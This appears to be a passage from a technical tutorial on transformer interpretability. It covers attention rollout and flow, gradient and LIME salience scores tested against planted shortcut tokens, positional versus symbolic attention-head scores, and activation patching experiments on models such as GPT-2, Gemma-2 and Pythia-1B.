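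Frequent words also had shorter vectors, but their attention weights were almost unrelated to frequency. So a model can suppress filler words through their values instead of their weights, as the averaging models described earlier do. An ordinary attention map doesn't show this.

Length still doesn't measure direction, so two long contributions can cancel each other or point in a direction that doesn't affect the classifier's output. The method also treats each layer separately, so it doesn't show which words a vector's information originally came from.

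### Tracing attention through the layers

*Attention rollout* is meant to trace information back to the input words. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) average the weights of all heads in a layer into one matrix $W$. To account for the residual connection, they assume that half of each new vector comes from the old one, which gives $A = \tfrac{1}{2}W + \tfrac{1}{2}I$. They then multiply the $A$ matrices of all the layers together.

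Suppose that in the first layer, "arrived" gives all its weight to "goalkeeper", while the marker and "goalkeeper" each attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the marker gives a weight of 0.9 to "arrived" and 0.1 to "goalkeeper". In a map of the second layer, the verb appears to matter most. In the rollout, half of the vector at "arrived" comes from "goalkeeper" after the first layer. "Goalkeeper" therefore accounts for 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.275 of the marker's final vector, "arrived" for 0.225, and the marker itself for 0.5.

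Abnar and Zuidema also proposed *attention flow*, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much can flow from each input word to the final vector. The smallest weight on a path limits the flow through it, whereas rollout multiplies all the weights on the path.

They tested both on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They compared the marker's attention with gradients and with *blank-out* scores, which measure how much the probability of the correct answer changes when an unknown-word token replaces a word. The table gives average rank correlations for the final layer.

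| Method | Correlation with blank-out | Correlation with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Attention rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Attention flow | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The improvement didn't carry over to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film reviews. There the correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

Rollout needs particular care when the question is about position. Abnar and Zuidema's model had no causal mask, and they warn that both methods favour early tokens in models that have one. In the earlier five-token example with residual connections, rollout gives the first word nearly twice the share of the fourth, although all the attention scores are equal. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to before using the methods on models with a causal mask.

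More recent work has found further limits. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, studied transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, with one token for each measurement. They examined how much the rows of the rollout matrix $R$ differ, using

$$\kappa(R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j |R_{ij} - R_{kj}|.$$

If κ is close to zero, all rows are nearly the same, so the marker's rollout would hardly differ from any other token's. In Biccari and colleagues' trained models, κ fell with depth. They note that similar rows alone aren't evidence that a model has learned anything, because multiplying attention matrices can produce them even without learning.

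Rollout and a gradient-based salience method agreed on some of the top measurements, but their complete rankings correlated only weakly. Rollout leaves out the value vectors, the normalization steps and the feedforward layers, so the paper treats it as a description of attention and not as an explanation of the prediction. These results are for tables of measurements, and text models may behave differently.

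Rollout also doesn't distinguish between possible answers, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out for image classifiers. It gives "The senator blamed the goalkeeper" one set of scores, which can't show that "senator" supports politics and "goalkeeper" supports sport.

### Salience scores

A *salience score* estimates how much each input token influenced the output. Unlike an attention weight, it takes the whole network into account. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, compared four common types of method:

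- *Gradient* methods calculate how fast the output changes as each number in a token's embedding changes. This gives a vector for each token, and its length, or the mean of its entries, serves as the score.
- *Gradient times input* multiplies this vector by the embedding itself (a dot product). The score can be negative, which means that the token counts against the answer.
- *Integrated gradients* averages the gradient along a path from an uninformative baseline, such as all zeros, to the actual input. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the two.
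- *LIME* hides random subsets of the words, records the model's outputs, and fits a linear model that predicts them from which words are visible.

Integrated gradients is meant for cases where the model is nearly certain. Suppose one word raises the score for "sport" from 0 to 6, which raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.998. At 6 the probability curve is almost flat, so gradient times input is only 0.015. Integrated gradients gives 0.498, the full increase in probability.

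Salience methods can disagree completely about the same prediction. When Bastings and colleagues applied four of them to a BERT model's prediction for one film review, the word "eastwood" got the highest score of any word from gradient length, the lowest from both gradient times input and LIME, and a middling score from integrated gradients. To judge which method is right, one has to know which words the model uses.

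### Planting a known shortcut

Bastings and colleagues solved this by planting a shortcut in the training data. They added artificial tokens, here called A, B and C, that didn't occur in the original texts, and tested three rules:

- *Single word*: A means label 0 and B means label 1.
- *Word in context*: A and B determine the label in the same way, but only if C is also in the text.
- *Ordered pair*: both A and B appear, and the label is 0 if A comes first and 1 if B does.

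They applied each rule to three datasets: short film reviews from SST2, longer ones from IMDB, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They created each synthetic example by sampling a real text, inserting the tokens at random positions and setting the label according to the rule, which made the datasets 20% larger. For the rules that involve two tokens, they also inserted just one of the tokens into some of the original texts and left the labels unchanged, so that the label couldn't be inferred from a single token.

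They then trained one model on the mixed data and another on the original data, and tested both on texts that all contained the shortcut. The models trained on mixed data scored at least 99.7%, and those trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. Nothing else in the test texts predicted the label, so the models trained on mixed data must have used the planted tokens. On the original test texts, training on mixed data lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points on average, so these models had also learned the real task.

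A good salience method should rank the planted tokens first. Bastings and colleagues measured *precision*, the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting the top one for the single-word rule and the top two for the others. The table gives results on IMDB for BERT and for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

| Method | BERT, single word | BERT, word in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single word | LSTM, word in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
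|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

For BERT, the length of the gradient worked best, although some researchers had dismissed it because it can't be negative. For the LSTM, gradient length found the single deciding word every time but only about half of the tokens in the two-token rules. So a method that finds a single deciding word can still fail when the answer depends on a combination of words.

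Small changes in how the salience scores were computed had large effects on the results. Taking the mean of the gradient's entries instead of its length ruined the results for BERT, probably because positive and negative entries cancel. For example, a gradient of (3, −3) has a length of 4.2 but a mean of 0. The integrated gradients results in the table use a baseline that suited each model, the mask token for BERT and the unknown-word token for the LSTM. For BERT and the single-word rule on IMDB, precision was 0.99 with the mask token as the baseline, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with padding tokens.

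Precision also doesn't show how far down the ranking a missed token is, so Bastings and colleagues measured the depth needed to find all planted tokens. For the LSTM and the ordered pair on toxic comments, gradient length and gradient mean had similar precision (0.56 and 0.60), but their depths were 13 and 21.

Each result comes from a single training run on an English task with two labels. The planted tokens were artificial, and real discriminative words may be less distinct. The experiments don't show which method would work best for a large language model, but developers could apply the same protocol to one.

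### Planting a positional shortcut

Bastings and colleagues inserted their tokens at random positions so the models couldn't learn a fixed position. The researchers expect their protocol to work for other shortcuts that highlighting can show, but doubt that people could recognize even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlighted texts.

An extension to positional shortcuts could work as follows:

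1. Insert both A and B into every synthetic text, with one of them at position 10. The token at position 10 determines the label. The other token comes before it in half of the texts and after it in the rest, so the order of the two doesn't predict the label.
2. Train one model on the mixed data and one on the original data, and check that they score near 100% and near 50% on the synthetic test texts.
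3. Swap A and B, which should reverse the label. Then move both away from position 10, after which they should no longer affect the answer.
4. Score each salience method on whether it ranks the token at position 10 above the other planted token.

A method that passes can find the token the model read, but it may not show why the model read it. If a text contains only A, at position 10, an accurate method should also highlight A for a model that has learned the single-word rule. A map that highlights "goalkeeper" in its usual place is ambiguous in the same way, as with the two attention heads in the first section.

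Comparing maps before and after moving the word helps, but the result depends on the method. For example, the positional head from that section attends mostly to position 2, and the word values are again 1 for "goalkeeper" and 0 for the fillers. If each word's value is the dot product of its embedding with a vector of length 1, the length of the word's gradient equals its attention weight, and gradient times input equals the attention weight times the value.

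| Sentence and word | Attention weight | Gradient length | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goalkeeper arrived late yesterday: "goalkeeper" | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| The goalkeeper arrived late yesterday: "yesterday" | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Late yesterday the goalkeeper arrived: "goalkeeper" | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Late yesterday the goalkeeper arrived: "yesterday" | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |

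After the move, the attention weight and the gradient length both highlight "yesterday", which exposes the positional shortcut. Gradient times input still ranks "goalkeeper" first, because the filler at position 2 contributes nothing to the output. The only sign of the problem in this score is its drop from 0.65 to 0.09, and a display that rescales each sentence's scores to the same maximum would hide the drop.

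This model has a single attention head, but BERT has 144. When the word moves, some of those heads may attend to its new position while others still attend to the old one. Attention maps alone don't show which heads the answer depends on, but activation patching, which replaces values inside the network, can test this.

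## Testing inside the network whether attention follows word or position

Comparing a head's attention maps before and after two words trade places can show whether the head follows word or position. But even Gemma-2-2b, a small language model, has 208 attention heads, too many to compare by eye for every swap. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) reduced the comparison to two scores per head in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*.

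### Two scores from one swap

For a fixed query, let $s(x, j)$ be the attention score that a head gives to the vector $x$ at position $j$. The head acts *positionally* on a text if this score depends only on $j$, so replacing the word at position $j$ doesn't change it. The head acts *symbolically* if the score depends only on $x$, so moving the word doesn't change it.

A head can meet both conditions only if all its scores are equal. If the score stays the same when "goalkeeper" moves from position 2 to position 5, and again when "yesterday" replaces it there, then "goalkeeper" at position 2 and "yesterday" at position 5 must have the same score. Urrutia and colleagues proved an approximate version of this result, which they call the exclusion principle. The variance of a head's scores is at most the mean squared change from replacing words plus the mean squared change from moving them.

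To measure real heads, they divide a text into blocks, swap two of the blocks, and compare the attention weights at the two places. Let $v = (d_i, d_j)$ be the average weights at the two places before the swap, $v'$ the weights at the same places afterwards, and $\tilde v = (d_j, d_i)$ the original weights in reverse order. The scores are

$$s_{\text{pos}} = \sum_{\text{swaps}} \alpha \cos(v', v), \qquad s_{\text{sym}} = \sum_{\text{swaps}} \alpha \cos(v', \tilde v),$$

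where cos is the cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths) and $\alpha$ is the importance of each swap.

Take two blocks with weights (0.7, 0.1). In a positional head, the weights stay put after the swap. Their similarity to the original weights is 1, and their similarity to the reversed weights is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.7}{0.7^2 + 0.1^2} = \frac{0.14}{0.50} = 0.28.$$

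In a content-based head, the weights follow the words and become (0.1, 0.7), so the positional score is 0.28 and the symbolic score is 1.

The factor $\alpha$ comes from a softmax over the differences $|d_i - d_j|$, divided by a temperature, so swaps that should move more attention count more. If a content-based head has weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 on three blocks, swapping the last two changes nothing and gives a similarity of 1 on both scores. A plain average over the three possible swaps would therefore raise the positional score from 0.28 to 0.52. With a temperature of 0.1, the uninformative swap contributes almost nothing and the score stays at 0.28.

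A head that spreads its attention evenly gets 1 on both scores, because (0.2, 0.2) is the same in either order. Two high scores therefore indicate a head with little focus, not one that is good at both. Weak focus also makes content-based and positional heads harder to tell apart. A content-based head that gives one block only twice the weight of the other still has a positional score of 0.8.

Urrutia and colleagues applied the scores to models from the Gemma-2, Qwen-2 and Llama-3 families. The prompt listed 256 people, each with a favourite colour, and ended with a question about one of them. The researchers swapped entries among nine evenly spaced places in the list. In Gemma-2-2b, heads in early layers tended to have high positional scores and heads in late layers high symbolic scores. Slow rotary frequencies were associated with symbolic behaviour and faster ones with positional behaviour,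 which fits the earlier results on rotary encodings.

The scores describe a head's behaviour on a particular prompt. When the question was about the first person in the list, most heads behaved symbolically, but fewer did as the person's entry moved towards the end. A head that follows content in one test may therefore follow position in another.

In later layers, the result can also depend on what the experimenter swaps. A vector there may contain information such as "second entry in the list". If a head's attention depends on this information and the experimenter swaps two vectors, the attention moves with the vector, so the head counts as symbolic by the definition. If the experimenter instead swaps two entries in the text, the vector for the new second entry contains the same information, and the head's attention stays on the second place.

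Some tasks require a head to use both word and position. Urrutia and colleagues studied one in which a symbol occurs at least twice, each time with a different number, and the model must return the number from the last occurrence. They proved that a simple one-layer model can't solve this task with a purely positional or purely symbolic head. The model can solve it with a head that has two rotary frequencies, one of them zero.

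### The number task and the letter task

Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, used the scores to track heads during training. They designed two tasks in which the model starts at the last token and follows a chain of one to four steps.

In the number task, each number gives the distance to the next token in the chain. In "a c 2 1", the final 1 leads one token back to the 2, which leads two tokens back to the answer, "a". In the letter task, the second letter of each token matches the first letter of the next token in the chain. In "a4 c7 ga fg", the token "fg" leads to "ga", which leads to the answer, "a4".

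They trained a 12-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on each task, using 432,000 sequences of 17 tokens. At first, both scores were high for every head, because random starting weights spread attention almost evenly. The heads then became *pure*, meaning that one score was high and the other low. In both tasks, accuracy reached its maximum once the necessary heads were pure.

The letter task needed only symbolic heads. The number task needed positional heads to count back and symbolic heads to carry the answer to the last layer. The model trained on the number task learned one-step chains first and longer chains later, while positional heads appeared one after another. The model trained on the letter task learned all chain lengths at nearly the same time, when the last necessary symbolic head appeared in the final layer. These observations come from one trained model per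 task, and the match in timing doesn't prove that the pure heads caused the rise in accuracy.

The input specifies the distance, just as it specified the relevant positions in the earlier tasks, so the positional heads here are not positional shortcuts.

Symbolic heads had a clear advantage on longer inputs. Urrutia and colleagues added irrelevant tokens at the start of the sequences, which left the chain and all its distances unchanged. Accuracy on the letter task stayed above 90% up to a length of 850 tokens, 50 times the training length. The model for the number task mostly failed on longer sequences.

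To explain this, they constructed a one-layer solution for each task and calculated the gap between the highest and second-highest attention scores. With a single rotary frequency and scores between −1 and 1, the gaps for a sequence of $n$ tokens satisfy

$$\Delta_{\text{position}} \le \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{content}} \le 1 - \cos(\omega - n\theta).$$

In the positional solution, each position corresponds to an angle on a circle. Some of these angles must get closer together as the number of positions grows, so the head can hardly distinguish the positions. In the symbolic solution, the letters are spread around the circle with an angle $\omega$ between neighbours, whatever the length of the text. Only the rotation $\theta$ per token shifts the letters from these angles.

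With eight letters, $\omega$ is 0.785. At $\theta = 0.0027$, a typical value in the trained letter model, increasing the length from 17 tokens to 100 lowers the limit on the symbolic gap from 0.26 to 0.13 and the limit on the positional gap from 0.068 to 0.002. Without rotation, the symbolic gap wouldn't shrink. These limits apply to the constructed heads. A real head combines many frequencies, which may help it separate positions.

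Urrutia and colleagues also gave one-step versions of the tasks to three commercial language models, with reasoning switched off. The table gives their accuracy.

| Tokens to search | GPT-5.4, number | GPT-5.4, letter | GPT-5.5, number | GPT-5.5, letter | Claude Sonnet 3.7, number | Claude Sonnet 3.7, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 98% | 96% | 55% | 87% | 40% | 92% |
| 32 | 45% | 99% | 23% | 96% | 15% | 88% |
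| 100 | 8% | 85% | 7% | 66% | 6% | 86% |
| 300 | 6% | 40% | 4% | 50% | 5% | 80% |

In longer sequences, all three models did much better on the letter task than on the number task. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-5.5 had trouble with the number task even at 12 tokens, so length doesn't explain the whole difference. Selection also favoured the letter task, because Urrutia and colleagues kept only models that scored at least 85% on it at 16 tokens. Their results fit the theory but don't show what kind of heads the models used, because the researchers tested only the models' answers.

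### Activation patching

A score for a head's attention doesn't show whether the answer depends on that head. Activation patching, which researchers also call an *interchange intervention*, tests this in four steps:

1. Run the model on an original sentence, such as "The goalkeeper arrived late yesterday", and record the answer.
2. Run it on a counterfactual sentence, such as "The senator arrived late yesterday", and save one internal value, such as the output of a particular head.
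3. Run the original sentence again, but replace that value with the saved one and let the later layers continue as usual.
4. Compare the new answer with the original one.

If the label changes from sport to politics, the head's output affects the answer. If the label doesn't change, the later layers may not use that output, or other heads may supply the same information.

However, this pair of sentences can't show whether a head follows the word or the position. Both topic words are at position 2, so the positional head and the content-based head from the first section would each change their output from 0.65 to −0.65. The experimenter needs texts in which following the word and following the position give different outputs.

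An early example is the indirect-object circuit, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Late heads copy a name to the output, and earlier heads steer them away from the repeated name, "John". The earlier heads could identify John by the word itself or by the position of its first occurrence, so the researchers constructed texts in which word and position indicated different names. Both affected the answer, and position had the larger effect. The model works out the position of the repeated name anew in each text, so the positional signal is not a fixed preference for one slot.

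### Three ways to retrieve a word

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) extended this approach to lists of facts about people and things. Most of its experiments used lists of 20 groups, but the following example has four pairs.

| Place in the list | Original text | Counterfactual text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
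| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They took the vector at the last token of the counterfactual run and put it into the original run, just before the model retrieves the answer. Without the patch, the answer is "tea". With it, the answer depends on what the vector contains:

- *Positional*: If the vector contains Ann's place in the counterfactual list, the second, the answer is "jam", from the second pair of the original text.
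- *Lexical*: If it contains the name "Ann", the answer is "ale", which Ann loves in the original text.
- *Reflexive*: If it contains a pointer to the counterfactual answer, the answer is "pie".

The model might also have answered "pie" because the patched vector already contained the finished answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a counterfactual answer that didn't occur in the original text, such as "cod". The patched model didn't give this answer, but it did when they patched one layer later, after retrieval. So at the earlier layer, the vector contained a pointer that needed a matching word in the text.

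The reflexive mechanism gets around a limit of the causal mask, which keeps the vector at each word from containing anything about later words. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model has to find "Tim", but it can't do so by searching for "tea" because "Tim" comes first in the text. The mechanism instead relies on the vector at "tea", which can store a pointer back to "Tim".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. They used two tasks for all nine models and ten tasks for two of them. With 20 groups, the positional mechanism largely determined the answer at the start and end of the list. In the middle, it explained only about 20% of Gemma-2-2b's answers. Many of the other answers came from nearby groups, as if the model represented position only roughly.

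The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more precise, and they mattered most in the middle of the list. The lexical mechanism dominated when the answer was the last item in its group, and the reflexive mechanism dominated when the answer was the first.

To test whether the three mechanisms together are enough to explain the answers, they fitted a formula to Gemma-2-2b's outputs after patching:

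$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_R].$$

Here $Y_i$ is the predicted score of the answer in group $i$. The positional term is a bell curve centered on place $i_P$, with a width $\sigma$ that depends on that place. The other two terms apply only to $i_L$ and $i_R$, the groups that the lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. Their weights also depend on the place.

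They compared the formula's predictions with the model's output probabilities on combinations of places that they hadn't used for fitting. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the full formula scored 0.95. A version in which position alone determines the answer scored 0.44, which is lower than the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability. A version with all three terms, but with a sharp positional peak instead of a bell curve, scored 0.85.

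When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put about 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this may be why models miss information in the middle of long texts.

"Position" in these experiments means a place in the list, not a fixed token number. The model must find "Ann" by content before it can use the place of her pair. In Gemma-2-2b, blocking attention from the last token to the word in the question across six layers reduced accuracy from 98% to 37%. A positional mechanism can therefore be part of a search for the right word. But the patches replaced a whole vector, so they don't show which heads produced or used each signal.

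### Replacing a key at a fixed position

To test whether a head follows the word or its position, an experimenter can replace one key and leave everything else unchanged. In "The goalkeeper arrived late yesterday", for example, replacing the key of "goalkeeper" with a filler's key lowers the score that the content-based head from the first section gives position 2 from 2 to 0, and the weight from 0.65 to 0.20. The positional head from that section still gives position 2 a weight of 0.65. The value vector at position 2 stays the same, so only the key can have caused the change.

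In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested this for bracket matching. In a string such as "( [ ] (", the next closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. That open bracket's distance from the end varies, so a head can't find it by attending to one fixed position.

They studied Pythia-1B, a language model with 16 layers, and identified a head in the fifteenth layer that helps find the matching bracket. They replaced the key at that bracket's position with one from another string that had a different type of opening bracket there. This kept the effect of the rotary encoding the same and changed only the content. Over 6,212 combinations of queries and replacement keys, the mean attention weight on the matching bracket fell from 0.1833 to 0.0632, a drop of 65.5%.

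A second test supports the view that this head relies on content. The rotary encoding, which carries position, applies to only 64 of the head's 256 query and key dimensions. Using all dimensions, the head gave its highest weight to the matching bracket in 17.57% of cases, averaged over distances of 2 to 24. It did so in 15.27% of cases using only the unrotated dimensions, and in 0.041% using only the rotated ones. The head could therefore do most of its matching without the rotary encoding.

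But 17.57% also means the highest weight usually fell on some other token. The head clearly responds to content but doesn't reliably find the right bracket by itself. Pythia-1B as a whole, using other heads and feedforward layers too, predicted the right closing bracket in about 60% of cases.

The key replacement also doesn't isolate the effect of bracket type. A key in the fifteenth layer can contain information about earlier brackets and the depth of nesting, and the other string may differ in these too. The experiment shows that position alone doesn't attract the head, but the head could still be responding to several kinds of content.

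In a separate experiment, Ji and colleagues removed the part of the head's output that distinguishes between closing brackets. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points from 61.4%, so the head's output matters for the answer. Connecting the two results would require replacing the key and measuring how much the answer changes through this head alone.

### What a full demonstration needs

To show that a model finds the discriminative word through a particular head, an experiment has to establish three things about the same head:

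1. When the word moves, the head's attention moves with it, including to positions that never held the word in training.
2. When another discriminative word replaces it, the output changes through this head. To test this, the experimenter patches in only this head's output from the run with the new word.
3. When a misleading word stands in the usual position, the head ignores it.

The third test can use the rule from the earlier conflict test, where the label depends on the job of the person who arrived.

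The table shows the tests applied to three invented heads. The positional head gives a score of 2 to position 2. The topic-word head gives a score of 2 to any word about sport or politics. The role-sensitive head gives a score of 2 only to the person who arrived. All other scores are 0. The values are 1 for the sport word, −1 for the political word and 0 for the fillers.

| Test | Positional head | Topic-word head | Role-sensitive head |
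|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on "goalkeeper" in "Late yesterday the goalkeeper arrived" | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Change in output when "senator" replaces "goalkeeper" there | 0.18 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Output for "The senator's goalkeeper arrived yesterday" | −0.56 | 0 | 0.56 |

Only the role-sensitive head passes all three tests. The topic-word head finds the word at any position, but it can't distinguish between two topic words. It fails the third test without using position, so failing that test doesn't prove that a head relies on a positional shortcut. Swapping the two words, as in "The goalkeeper's senator arrived yesterday", distinguishes the two kinds of failure. The positional head's output changes sign with the word at position 2, while the topic-word head's output stays at 0.

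The second test can miss a head that matters, because other heads may do the same work. When Wang, Variengien and colleagues switched off the heads in GPT-2 small that copied the name, *backup heads* took over much of their role. An experimenter who removes one head at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

Ji and colleagues measured how large this error can be. They set the outputs of Pythia-1B's eight first-layer heads to zero, one at a time and all together, and measured the fall in the model's preference for the right closing bracket over a wrong one, which was about 3.5 before the intervention. At training step 32,000, zeroing the heads one at a time lowered the preference by a total of only 0.08, but zeroing them together lowered it by 2.80. At the end of training, the two figures were much closer, at 1.33 and 1.56. It is therefore important to test groups of heads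 as well as single heads, and the right grouping can change during training.

Patching can also put the network into a state that no text would produce. For example, later layers have never processed a "senator" key together with a "goalkeeper" value, so their response may be poor evidence of how the model normally works. Setting an output to zero has the same problem, because it also removes the part of the output that is the same in every text.

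The measured effect of removing a head can depend heavily on what replaces its output. On artificial bracket strings, setting the outputs of the eight first-layer heads to zero lowered the preference for the correct bracket by 1.78, but replacing each output with its average at the same position lowered it by only 0.14. Most of what the heads contributed on these strings therefore didn't depend on the particular brackets. The specific content mattered much more for brackets in natural contexts, where zeroing lowered the preference by 2.28 and averaging lowered it by 1.69.

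Controls can show whether a patch does more than disturb the network. Ji and colleagues removed the directions that represent the open brackets from the outputs of a group of early heads and feedforward layers, and accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. When they removed the same number of random directions, accuracy stayed between 58.4% and 62.6%. For the goalkeeper sentences, a suitable control patches in the head's output from a sentence with "striker" in the same place. That patch disturbs the network in a similar way, but the label should still be sport.
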